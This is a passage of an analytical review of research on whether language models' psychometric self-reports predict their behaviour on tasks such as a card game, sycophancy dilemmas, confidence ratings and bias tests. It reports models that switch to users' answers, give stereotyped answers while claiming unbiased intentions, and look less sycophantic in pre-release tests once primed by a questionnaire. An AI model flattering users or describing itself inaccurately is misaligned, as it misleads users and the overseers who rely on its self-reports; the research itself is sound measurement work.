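Researchers can check a model's self-reports directly by testing its behaviour. Psychologists have many short laboratory tasks that measure behaviour, and many of them work as text. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires and a set of these tasks to 12 post-trained models, ranging from a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They then tested whether a model's trait scores predicted its behaviour in the same direction as in people.

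The questionnaires were the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which asks about self-control and sticking to goals. The tasks covered four kinds of behaviour:

- risk-taking: 32 cards lie face down. Good cards add points, while a bad card takes points away and ends the game. The model states how many cards it wants to turn over. Psychologists call this the Columbia Card Task.
- social bias: the model gets a list of words such as "peace", "violence" and "gentle" and assigns each to one of two groups, for example Black or White. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference.
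- honesty: the model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
- sycophancy: the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The score is how often the model switches.

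Some of these tasks fit their names loosely. The honesty task measures how well a model can identify the limits of its knowledge, so a model could do badly without deliberately misleading anyone. The bias task comes from the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words because speed is hard to fake. The text version has no timing, openly asks the model to sort the words, and requires it to put "violence" with one group or the other.

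Each model completed every questionnaire and task 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The system prompts were an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions", so the results describe the models as default assistants.

### What post-training did to the questionnaire scores

Han and colleagues also gave the questionnaires to six small base models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Scores for extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly.

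Han and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict from trait scores whether a model has had post-training. The coefficient for openness was 1.48, which means that each extra standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds that the model is post-trained by e^1.48, or about 4.4, when the other scores stay the same. They describe this as openness being about 1.5 standard deviations higher after post-training, but the coefficient is a change in log-odds, not a difference in openness scores.

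Post-training also made the answers steadier from run to run. Han and colleagues report that variability fell by 40 percent for the Big Five and 45 percent for self-regulation, although agreeableness showed no significant change. The traits also became more closely related. In post-trained models, self-regulation correlated positively with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and negatively with neuroticism. In base models, it correlated reliably only with conscientiousness and agreeableness.

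Han and colleagues interpret this as a more human-like profile, since most of the links also exist in people. Social desirability bias would produce the same pattern, because each link is between two flattering answers. The extraversion result gives some reason to prefer that explanation. Extraversion had the largest coefficient of the five traits in post-trained models, but studies of people give mixed results on whether extraverts have more self-control.

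### How often traits predicted behaviour

For each model and task, Han and colleagues estimated how behaviour changed with each self-reported trait, and compared the direction of the association with the one they expected from research on people. Agreeable people, for example, should take fewer risks and defer more often to the opinions of others. About 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the expected direction, compared with the 50 percent that guessing would give.

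The percentages for the individual traits work out to about 84 significant associations out of 350, of which 44 had the expected sign. If self-reports and behaviour were unrelated, about 17 or 18 associations would still be significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. Some real relationships may therefore be present, though the tests reuse the same runs and aren't independent. The predictions from human psychology about the direction of the relationships failed.

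Larger models did somewhat better. Across all associations, significant or not, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction in 43 to 50 percent of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64 percent, GPT-4o in 68 percent and Qwen3 235B in 82 percent. Only the interval for Qwen3 235B excluded 50 percent, and one such result among 12 models is weak evidence by itself.

Pooling the models can also hide opposite effects. Higher self-rated agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the six large models, as expected, but with less among the six small ones. Both results were significant, yet the relationship nearly vanished across all 12 models.

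The expected directions are partly a matter of judgement. Han and colleagues treat the effect of neuroticism on risk-taking as unclear in people, while Kocielnik and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, expect neurotic respondents to take less risk. For the link between agreeableness and sycophancy, Han and colleagues cite a study of how well agreeable people understand the thoughts of others, which is different from giving in to them. Choosing different expected directions would change the 52 percent, but probably not enough to make it a good score.

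### Telling a model to be agreeable

Default assistants vary little in their traits, so Han and colleagues also tried to change those traits. In one experiment they told models to play an agreeable persona, and in another a persona with strong self-control, using three styles of prompt for each. They then tested whether they could tell from the scores which runs had used the persona.

The persona was easy to identify from questionnaire answers. Under the agreeable persona, the coefficients for self-rated agreeableness were between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the style of prompt. Those for sycophancy were between −0.05 and 0.32, and not all were significant. Risk-taking did not distinguish the self-controlled persona from the default. That persona also changed questionnaire scores for other traits. It raised conscientiousness even more than it raised self-regulation, and lowered agreeableness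 and openness.

The abstract reports "little or inconsistent effect" on behaviour, while a lay summary for the 2026 version of *The Personality Illusion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a "much weaker effect". The lay summary's wording fits the sycophancy result better, because at least one style of prompt had a significant effect.

It is also debatable how an agreeable persona should behave in this task. Agreeableness includes kindness and cooperation, and a kind person may refuse to change their mind about whether it is acceptable to sacrifice a stranger. If so, the task only partly measured agreeableness, and even a fully effective persona could leave the sycophancy score unchanged. The self-control result is harder to explain this way, because turning over fewer cards is close to what self-control ordinarily means.

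### Was the test too hard?

Kocielnik and colleagues raise two objections to this kind of experiment. First, broad traits predict specific acts only weakly even in people, with correlations rarely above r = .20, so a weak result in models may reflect a limitation of the Big Five rather than of the models. Second, Han and colleagues collected the self-reports and the behaviour in separate sessions, matched only by settings such as temperature, so a model working on the card game had no access to what it had said about itself.

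The weakness of broad traits as predictors explains only part of the result. If a trait correlated .20 with a task within a model, only about one test in six would reach significance with 27 runs, so a significance rate like 24 percent would not be surprising. But nearly all the significant correlations would have the right sign, whereas Han and colleagues found that about half did.

Unreliable scores are a more serious problem. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models the BFI in two separate sessions under each combination of temperature, seed and system prompt, then correlated the two sets of scores within each model. For default assistants, the correlations ran from .01 for openness to .10 for neuroticism. The differences between runs were almost entirely noise. When a model scored slightly higher on openness under one setting, it was no more likely to score higher when the researchers ran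 that setting again.

With reliabilities this low, even a perfectly measured behaviour could correlate with openness at no more than √.01, or .10, and with neuroticism at no more than √.10, or about .32. An experiment that looks for trait differences between runs of one default assistant therefore has very little reliable variation to detect. If it fails, we learn little about whether a model with a high average score behaves differently from a model with a low one.

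Kocielnik and colleagues argue that noise is not the cause, because Cronbach's alpha for the BFI is acceptable in most of their models. But scores on all nine agreeableness items can rise together in one run and fall together in the next, which gives a good alpha even though the overall score changes between runs.

### Asking about one specific behaviour

To test the objections, Kocielnik and colleagues replaced the broad traits with a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to explain why people do or don't do particular things. According to the theory, an intention to act depends on three things: the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have over it. The intention in turn leads to the act. The questions name the act, its setting and its time frame, so they are much narrower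 than personality items. The two kinds of item look like this:

- Big Five, neuroticism: "I see myself as someone who worries a lot", rated from 1 to 5
- Theory of Planned Behavior, intention: "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently in the Columbia Card Task", with the next 20 rounds as the time frame, rated from 1 to 7

The study tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on versions of the same four tasks. For each task, the researchers named two strategies and gave the model a separate questionnaire about each. For the card game, the strategies were loss-averse and gain-seeking play. For sycophancy, they were judging independently and deferring to the user when uncertain. For honesty, they were matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable. For bias, they were categorising words without bias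 and categorising them quickly and intuitively.

The behaviour score measured how closely the model's choices matched the strategy named in the questionnaire. The model was never prompted to act consistently with its answers.

When the questionnaire and the task were given in the same session, the correlation between them averaged .40 over risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the three behaviours that the theory treats as voluntary. That falls within the range of .25 to .50 that Kocielnik and colleagues give for intentions and behaviour in people. The correlation was .67 for honesty, .47 for sycophancy and .22 for risk-taking. Correlations for the Big Five did not exceed .07 on any of the three. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, only 3 were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and 2 of those had the wrong sign.

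Models differed widely. Across all four tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached .75 and Qwen3 235B .72, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at −.53. The more Claude 3.7 Sonnet endorsed an honesty strategy, the less its confidence ratings followed that strategy.

### What the correlation of .40 consists of

The comparison favours the new questionnaire by design. Its items describe the strategy that the behaviour score measures, whereas "worries a lot" does not describe anything in the card game. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that this specificity is the advantage they wanted to test.

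A bigger difficulty is that each setting of a model appears twice in this study, once for each strategy. In people, a correlation between intention and behaviour usually means that those with stronger intentions act on them more often. Here, for sycophancy, honesty and bias, the observations form two separate clusters, one per strategy, with no smooth relationship inside either cluster. This is like asking commuters how firmly they intend to take the bus and how firmly they intend to drive, and finding that they give the higher rating to what they end up doing. The result shows that the answers can tell two opposite strategies apart, but not that a somewhat stronger intention leads to somewhat more of the behaviour.

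Risk-taking is the exception, with a gradual trend inside each cluster. In a stricter test, Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted a model's rating of one strategy from its rating of the other for each setting, did the same for behaviour, and correlated the differences. This removes any general tendency to give high ratings. The correlation for risk-taking rose from .22 to .46, while the one for sycophancy fell to −.02. The correlation for honesty became negative, at −.37, but the researchers do not interpret it because the two honesty strategies are not opposites. Risk-taking therefore has the best support for a link between how much a model endorses a strategy and how far it follows it, although it had the weakest result in the main analysis.

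For these reasons I would not put much weight on the phrase "human-level coherence", which Kocielnik and colleagues use for the .40.

The only result that supports the Big Five comes from comparing models with each other. Models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as expected. But models with higher average openness showed more bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected from people. With 11 models and eight pairs of trait and task, a couple of significant results in different directions don't establish whether Big Five scores predict behaviour.

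*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026), the first version of the 25-model study mentioned earlier, tested a questionnaire of 300 items on 12 kinds of model behaviour, in case the Big Five describe the wrong things. The new scores did not predict behaviour either, so replacing human traits with broad traits of language models is apparently not enough. The items in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment also differ in that they name the task that follows.

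### Removing the questionnaire from view

If a model rates its intention to judge independently as "7" and then works on the dilemmas in the same session, that rating is still in its context. Its responses may stay consistent with the rating, as they would with any earlier text. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues ran the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions with the same settings. They also checked how closely the results of each measure matched between the two types of session.

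| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Questionnaire, repeated | Behaviour, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The first two columns give the correlation between questionnaire and behaviour. The correlation mostly persisted for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. Only 2 of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation over all tasks: Claude Haiku 4.5 (.75 to .65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.38 to .66). The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the only model to beat chance in Han and colleagues' experiment, fell from .72 to −.14.

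The honesty average also combines two very different groups of models. In separate sessions, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had honesty correlations between .86 and .97, while seven others were at .15 or below. For most of these models, then, the questionnaire barely predicted how they would rate their confidence in a new session.

The last two columns show why sycophancy collapsed. The models' answers about deferring to users were fairly repeatable, at .59, but their behaviour was not. They switched to the user's answer in 0 percent of dilemmas after a questionnaire about independent judgement, 43 percent after one about deferring when uncertain, and 55 percent with no questionnaire. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 went from hardly ever giving in to giving in most of the time.

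If a safety team asks a model about its independence and then measures its sycophancy in the same conversation, its pre-release tests could therefore show a rate near zero. The same model could still agree with users in ordinary use, where no questionnaire comes first.

Even a questionnaire that did not mention the task changed behaviour. When models filled in the BFI first, they switched answers in 17 percent of dilemmas instead of 55, and turned over about 13 cards instead of 9. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the items make traits and values salient to the model. Any long preamble might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not include an unrelated text of the same length for comparison. Whatever the cause, a researcher who runs the questionnaire first is no longer measuring the assistant's default behaviour.

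### Priming or a common cause

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why self-report and behaviour might agree. One is priming, where a questionnaire in the context window shifts the model's behaviour towards its answers. The other is a common cause, where training has shaped both the answers and the behaviour, so they match even without the questionnaire in context. A correlation that disappears when the questionnaire and the task are run in separate sessions therefore came from priming, and one that remains needs another explanation.

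They back this up with a second measure. Within a shared session, they calculated how far the self-reports moved when the named strategy changed, and divided this by how far the behaviour moved. A ratio below 1 means that changing the questionnaire's wording moved the behaviour more than the answers, as one would expect from priming. The ratio was 0.12 for sycophancy, 0.56 for risk-taking, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for bias. Ranking the tasks by the size of their correlations in separate sessions gives the same order. With only four tasks, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24, so the result is suggestive at best.

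The argument against priming is convincing for honesty and bias, but the argument for a common cause in training is less complete. Both sessions used the same system prompt, and Kocielnik and colleagues note that their questionnaire scores shift with it. A prompt that makes a model more careful could affect both its answers and its confidence ratings, even in separate sessions. The researchers could not look inside most of the models to find out where the agreement arises, and they say this work remains to be done on open models.

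### Why the bias result is negative

Implicit bias is the exception, with a strong negative correlation in both kinds of session. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted this. In people, stated attitudes correlate only about .15 to .25 with the Implicit Association Test, and the relationship sometimes reverses when people try hard to suppress a bias. They propose that something comparable happens in models, because safety training teaches a model to state unbiased intentions while the associations it learned from its training text remain. The reversal was strongest in the two Claude models, at −.97 and −.95, and nearly absent in Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick.

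They also describe the result as models with stronger intentions to be unbiased giving more stereotyped answers, but the scoring allows a simpler explanation. A model that always sorts words in line with the stereotype would match the "unbiased" strategy poorly, say at 0.1, and the "fast and intuitive" strategy well, say at 0.9. If it rates its intention to be unbiased at 7 and its intention to be intuitive at 4, the higher rating goes with the poorer match, so the correlation is negative even though the model's intentions never changed its behaviour.

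The figures fit this account. Behaviour on the bias task was almost perfectly repeatable (.98), and most models gave strongly stereotyped answers whether or not they had seen a questionnaire. In the stricter test, which compares the two strategies within each setting, the negative correlation also became a weak positive one (.16). On either reading, a model's claim that it will sort words without bias is no evidence that it will. Better evidence is needed to show that stronger claims go with more bias.

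### Personas steadied the answers but not the behaviour

There is no reason to expect a model's character to differ between runs when only the temperature and random seed change. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 30 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic character descriptions. The personas included a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians.

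The personas made self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between sessions rose from .01 to .61 for openness and from .02 to .33 for extraversion. The correlations for conscientiousness and neuroticism barely changed, presumably because a job or a hobby suggests more about someone's curiosity or sociability than about how tidy or anxious they are. Correlations for the Theory of Planned Behavior scales also rose, by .14 to .20.

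With personas, none of the nine models that had lost coherence between self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions regained it. Coherence also fell in the two models that had kept it, from .65 to .40 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from .66 to .50 in Llama 3.3 70B. The result for sycophancy improved slightly, from −.07 to .09. Self-reported openness had become fairly repeatable, so noise can no longer explain why it failed to predict behaviour. This makes the persona results a fairer test of openness than the results from default assistants.

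These personas are still a limited test of whether a model can act in character. A description of a discus thrower doesn't imply how many cards he would turn over, or whether he would change his mind about a moral dilemma. Han and colleagues' personas were more relevant, because the prompts named the trait that the task was meant to show. The two experiments used different kinds of persona and had similar results, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the wording of a particular persona.

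### Checking the tasks on people

Every study so far relies on the assumption that its tasks would reveal the trait in a person. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) lists several other studies that compare self-reports with behaviour, including work on values and on moral choices, and notes that each measures the gap in a new setting of its own design. If a model's agreeableness score fails to predict how it answers moral dilemmas, the problem could be the score, the model or the dilemmas.

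*ActTraitBench* addresses the last possibility by testing the tasks on people. The researchers also gave these participants the BFI-2, and revised the tasks based on how well behaviour in them matched the self-ratings. An LLM judge converts a model's responses into trait scores. Human annotators agreed closely with the judge, although the scores may still depend on the choice of judge model and scoring instructions.

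If a team tries many versions of a task on the same participants and keeps those that correlate best with the questionnaire, some of those correlations will be partly due to chance and will shrink in a new sample. The researchers therefore recommend checking the selected versions on independent participants. They also caution that a link between trait and behaviour in people may not hold in models. For example, a task in which agreeable people share more of their money could, in a model, mostly measure how it interprets the instructions.

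## Self-descriptions compared with answers to ordinary requests

An assistant's character matters mostly because of how it answers ordinary requests, such as those for advice, explanations or help with writing. Several groups have therefore compared questionnaire scores with single answers to realistic prompts. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* for eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They gave the models the BFI-44, a ten-item version of it, and two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures ten values such as benevolence, power and hedonism. In most experiments the models had no persona, so the results describe default assistants.

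### Turning the probability of a reply into a profile

Song and colleagues calculated how much probability each model assigned to a fixed set of replies. They did not have the models write their own replies because they consider ratings of free text too prone to error. The replies come from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries with five possible replies each. Some of the queries come from chats with language models and others from advice columns and forums. To find out what each reply expresses, the dataset's creators had 681 people fill in short questionnaires and rate how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply was tagged for agreeableness, for example, if its ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with the raters' agreeableness scores.

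The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A model's score for a trait c is

score(c) = average over queries of [average log P(reply | query) over that query's replies tagged c].

Suppose one query has two replies tagged for agreeableness, with log-probabilities of −40 and −50, and another has a single tagged reply at −35. The first query averages −45, so the agreeableness score is (−45 − 35) / 2 = −40. Averaging within each query first gives every query the same weight, however many tagged replies it has. The scores then rank the traits by how likely the model is to write replies tagged for them.

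The questionnaires produced similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of .74 between the two values questionnaires and .77 between the two versions of the BFI. The correlations between questionnaires and replies were much lower, at .31 and .28 for values and .26 and .11 for the Big Five. For the BFI-44, the correlation ranged from −.50 in two of the models to .90 in Qwen3 235B, though with only five traits to rank, a few swaps can produce large differences.

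Each correlation is calculated across the traits within one model, so a trait's rank depends partly on which replies are tagged with it. The most obvious problem is length, because every extra token lowers a reply's summed log-probability. A 100-token reply is about twice as far below zero as a 50-token reply that is equally likely per token. If the agreeable replies were longer than the others, agreeableness would rank low in every model. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with log-probabilities divided by length, and the gap between the methods remained. Other differences between the replies, such as formality, could still affect the ranking.

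They also checked that the fixed replies were plausible. For each query, they mixed the five replies with ten the model had written and ranked all fifteen by probability. The highest-ranked of the five had a median rank of 4.

### Why the consistency between items disappeared

If a model has a general tendency to be agreeable, it should rate all the agreeableness items high and also favour agreeable replies across many queries. Song and colleagues measured this consistency with eta-squared, the share of the variation in item scores explained by the items' traits. It would be 1 if every agreeableness item scored 5 and every neuroticism item scored 2.

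On the questionnaires, eta-squared averaged .53 for the 40 values items (about .23 by chance) and .49 for the BFI-44 (about .09 by chance). In the replies, it fell to the level of chance for both, averaging about .04 for values. A model that was likely to write one benevolent reply was no more likely than chance to favour other benevolent replies.

To explain this, Song and colleagues propose that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. The BFI phrase "has a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness. One of the queries tagged for agreeableness is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, without naming the trait. The researchers showed models an item with the definition of a trait and asked whether the item measured it. The models' average F1 score was between .69 and .83 on the questionnaires, but .09 on the queries and replies.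 F1 combines the share of correct matches that a model found with the share of its claimed matches that were correct. A model that recognises the trait can give consistent answers to every item about it, even if it shows no such tendency in other contexts.

As a more direct test, they rewrote all 84 items of the longer questionnaires to make the traits less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Eta-squared for the BFI-44 fell from .49 to .24, and it declined in all eight models. For the values questionnaire it fell from .53 to .43, which was not statistically significant. The new version of "talkative" describes a more extreme and less flattering habit, so some of the lost consistency may come from a change in meaning. An eta-squared of .24 is still well above chance, so either the models still recognised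 the trait in many rewritten items, or recognition explains only part of the consistency.

Training seems to strengthen the effect, at least for values. Song and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained to follow instructions. After training, eta-squared rose from .42 to .61 on the original values items but stayed at about .45 on the rewritten ones. All four pairs showed this pattern, but with only four pairs the lowest possible p-value in this test is .0625. The BFI-44 showed no consistent change.

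Many people can tell that a question about forgiveness is about kindness and still answer it accurately, so recognisable items are not a flaw in themselves. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether people's questionnaire scores are related to these replies. They used four-fifths of the dataset's participants to work out which replies go with which traits, and tested the result on the remaining fifth. Participants identified more with the replies that matched their questionnaire profiles.

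This gives some reason to expect a connection in models, but people had an easier test than the models. They rated themselves both times, once on the questionnaire and once on how much a reply resembled their own thinking, and nobody measured what they would actually write. The pattern the models had to reproduce was also weak in people. When the researchers scored the replies using ratings from held-out participants, eta-squared for values was .08, against .02 by chance.

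Song and colleagues also gave seven of the models demographic personas, such as a man, a right-wing voter or someone over 80, and compared the resulting changes in their values with real group differences from the European Social Survey. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was .60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −.03 for the replies to the queries. The questionnaire answers moved in the right direction, but the changes were more than three times as large as the human group differences. An item about tradition encourages a model to exaggerate its persona's age or politics, while most of the queries do not.

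### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras replaced human traits and values with things that language models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers or giving in to a user who objects. Of the 300 items in this questionnaire, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 described a scenario with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 statements kept 100 of them, in five groups:

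- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with them
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests
- boldness: originality and a readiness to give opinions
- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor. One boldness prompt asks for restaurant recommendations, which a model can give as a strong opinion or a neutral list. Each model answered every prompt five times, for 2,500 answers in total. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the answers on five statements, one per factor, and no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on the same statements, with a median of 37 human ratings per model.

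The table gives the correlations across the 25 models. The last two columns show the reliability of the human ratings and the first correlation corrected for unreliability.

| Factor | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and humans, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
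| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

Humans and judges agreed moderately well about how the models behave (.51 on average), so the models did differ in ways a questionnaire could measure. But the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only .09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. For some models, the gap between the two was large. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report was slightly below average in guardedness, while human raters put it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report was two standard deviations below average, and the raters put it slightly above average.

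Self-ratings and human ratings came closest to agreeing on verbosity, where they correlated .40. Self-rated verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote, but .26 with disclaimers and .35 with offers of further help. Human ratings of verbosity correlated .44 with word count, so they also reflected more than length. A long answer doesn't seem verbose if the question needs one. The self-ratings may therefore reflect how much unrequested material a model adds, but with 25 models the interval around .40 runs from −.18 to .70.

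The wording of the scales may also explain some of the contrast. One verbosity item, "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", is nearly the same as the statement raters judged, "the AI provided more information than what was asked for". The deference scale matches its rating much less closely. Raters judged whether the model deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgement, but a model's deference score can also rise if it denies that it matches answer length to the question or that it acknowledges errors directly. A near-zero correlation for deference could mean that the scale and the raters measured different things.

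Another weakness of the published scoring key is that it reverses every item on the responsiveness and deference scales and none on the guardedness and boldness scales. A model that tends to agree with any statement would therefore score high on guardedness and boldness and low on responsiveness and deference. The three largest correlations between scales have the signs this would produce: −.63 between responsiveness and boldness, −.64 between deference and guardedness, and .43 between responsiveness and deference. The remaining correlations are weak, so acquiescence can't explain everything, but it could have raised the scales' high internal consistency, as Contreras acknowledges.

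Across the 12 topics that Contreras started from, even the two kinds of self-report were almost unrelated, with models' scores on the rated statements correlating −.07 on average with their choices in the scenarios. Some of the gap between self-descriptions and answers to ordinary requests may therefore arise because models respond differently when they rate a statement than when they face something more like a conversation, whether they imagine their answer or write it.

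### What a correction for unreliability can and can't repair

A model's average human rating depends on which answers and which raters happened to be included. To estimate this noise, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and checked how well the halves agreed. The correction divides the observed correlation by the limit that the two reliabilities set:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the ratings).

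The questionnaire scores were almost perfectly repeatable, so their reliability is close to 1 and has little effect on the result. For verbosity, the ratings had a reliability of .31, so the corrected correlation is .40 / √.31, or about .72. Contreras reports .71, presumably because of rounding. If the estimates are right, self-rated verbosity would agree fairly well with human impressions, given enough ratings per model.

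The same correction gives −.14 / √.62, or −.18, for guardedness. Dividing by a number below 1 moves a correlation further from zero and never changes its sign, so correcting for noise in the ratings cannot turn this result into agreement. Guardedness also had the most reliable ratings of the five factors, so its correlation needed the least correction. Sampling error could have hidden a positive correlation, but the upper end of the confidence interval is .16, which is still only about .2 after correction. The interval for verbosity is far wider, so .71 is a very rough estimate.

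The correction also assumes that the prompts gave models a chance to show the trait. Sixteen of the 20 prompts were not about guardedness, and a cautious model may have had little reason to be cautious when someone asked for a restaurant. On the four prompts meant to test guardedness, the correlation was .35, with an interval from −.05 to .62. Contreras treats this as an idea for future work because it rests on six to nine ratings per model, but it is still a reason not to conclude that models that call themselves more guarded act less guarded. An early version of the study reported a positive correlation for guardedness across all the prompts, but it disappeared when Contreras fixed an error in how the scores were calculated.

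### When LLM judges agree with self-reports

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings, although both groups rated answers from the same models. A developer who used LLM judges to validate this scale would have concluded that it works. Adding more judges or checking that they agree wouldn't reveal the problem if they all shared the same preference.

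The correlation may arise because the judges and the tested models learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The judges would then rate highly the same polish found in the models' self-descriptions. Surface features don't seem to explain the correlation, since it rose from .53 to .67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

But perhaps there is nothing to explain. All three measures might reflect a single underlying quality, real responsiveness, with different amounts of noise. Let i, h and j be the correlations of the self-reports, human ratings and judge ratings with that quality, none of them negative. If nothing else connects the measures, each pair should correlate at the product of its two values:

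- self-report and humans: ih
- self-report and judges: ij
- humans and judges: hj

Multiplying the last two gives ij × hj = ih × j², which is at most ih because j² can't be more than 1. The correlation between self-reports and humans should therefore be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59, or about .31 (Contreras reports .32 from unrounded values). The observed correlation was .18, about .14 lower.

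With 25 models, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −.36 to +.07. This includes zero, so the data can't rule out a single common quality. The earlier version of the study claimed to rule it out, before Contreras corrected the scoring.

Contreras also tested directly whether .53 is larger than .18 and found a just significant difference (p = .04, with no correction for testing five factors). That result is harder to interpret because the LLM judges rated all 2,500 answers and the humans only 300. The human averages are therefore probably noisier, and noise alone would lower their correlation with the self-reports. The bound doesn't have this problem, since noise in the human ratings reduces h, which appears on both sides. The bound is therefore the more convincing test, but its result was inconclusive. Developers can still follow the practical advice to check LLM judges against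 human ratings before using them to validate a questionnaire.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

For some behaviour, researchers can do without raters and simply count. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compared tests of sexism, racism and moral values with tasks of this kind. The tests agreed with each other much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of .47. The researchers then compared the test scores with three tasks:

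- sexism: the model writes reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations, and software counts gender-stereotyped words.
- racism: a white or Black user asks where to live in one of ten American cities, and the model recommends five neighbourhoods from a list. The score is the difference in how well-off those neighbourhoods are.
- moral values: the model gives advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who underperforms, and GPT-4o judges which course of action the advice supports.

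The letters are scored with an odds ratio. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 words in letters about men refer to ability, compared with 160 of the 10,000 words in letters about women. The odds are 200 / 9,800 and 160 / 9,840, and their ratio is about 1.26. A value above 1 means the model uses stereotypically male vocabulary more for men.

Test scores correlated weakly or negatively with task results for moral values. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers on the test tended to show more bias in the task. Within a model family, larger models often scored lower on the racism test but recommended more unequal neighbourhoods. The researchers suggest that a blunt item about whether women are too easily offended triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. A company that chose between two models by their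 test scores could therefore release the more biased one.

The result for sexism is less secure than the one for racism. The published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". If the researchers used the list as printed, "her talent" would add a communal word to a woman's letter, while "his talent" would add none to a man's. A model that uses more pronouns would look more sexist as a result. The neighbourhood task doesn't have this problem because it compares recommendations for two users who differ only in race.

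### Stories about ambiguous pictures

Another approach is to hide the purpose of the test. Psychologists have long used projective tests, in which people describe inkblots or make up stories about ambiguous pictures, in the hope that their answers will reveal what they wouldn't say directly. The validity of these tests in people is disputed. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts three of them for models that play assigned personas. It uses newly generated inkblots and pictures, which the models couldn't have seen in training, and unfinished sentences for the models to complete. A language model scores the persona's responses on scales such as self-esteem and emotional investment in relationships, then estimates the persona's traits from those scores.

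For the Big Five, Wang and colleagues used 15 anime characters and took the correct trait levels from an online personality database. The BFI-44 questionnaire matched 37 percent of the levels exactly. The projective tests matched between 24 and 33 percent, depending on which of three small models scored them, and were also less stable. When the researchers told the personas that they were in a job interview, agreement with the original Big Five results was .84 for the questionnaire and between .23 and .63 for the projective tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

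Wang and colleagues see an advantage for their method in assessing depression and suicide risk, which they tested with 15 simulated counselling clients. When a new framing changed answers on the suicide questionnaire, most of the changes were towards looking healthier, 71 percent in a job interview and 88 percent in a confidential counselling session. They report no such bias in the projective tests. But these clients' projective results under the new framings agreed with their original results at about the level of chance or below, and scores that are mostly noise will often show no consistent direction. With one of the scoring models, the projective tests did show the bias. Under the interview framing, 82 percent of the changes in their depression scores were towards less depression, compared with 52 percent for the questionnaire.

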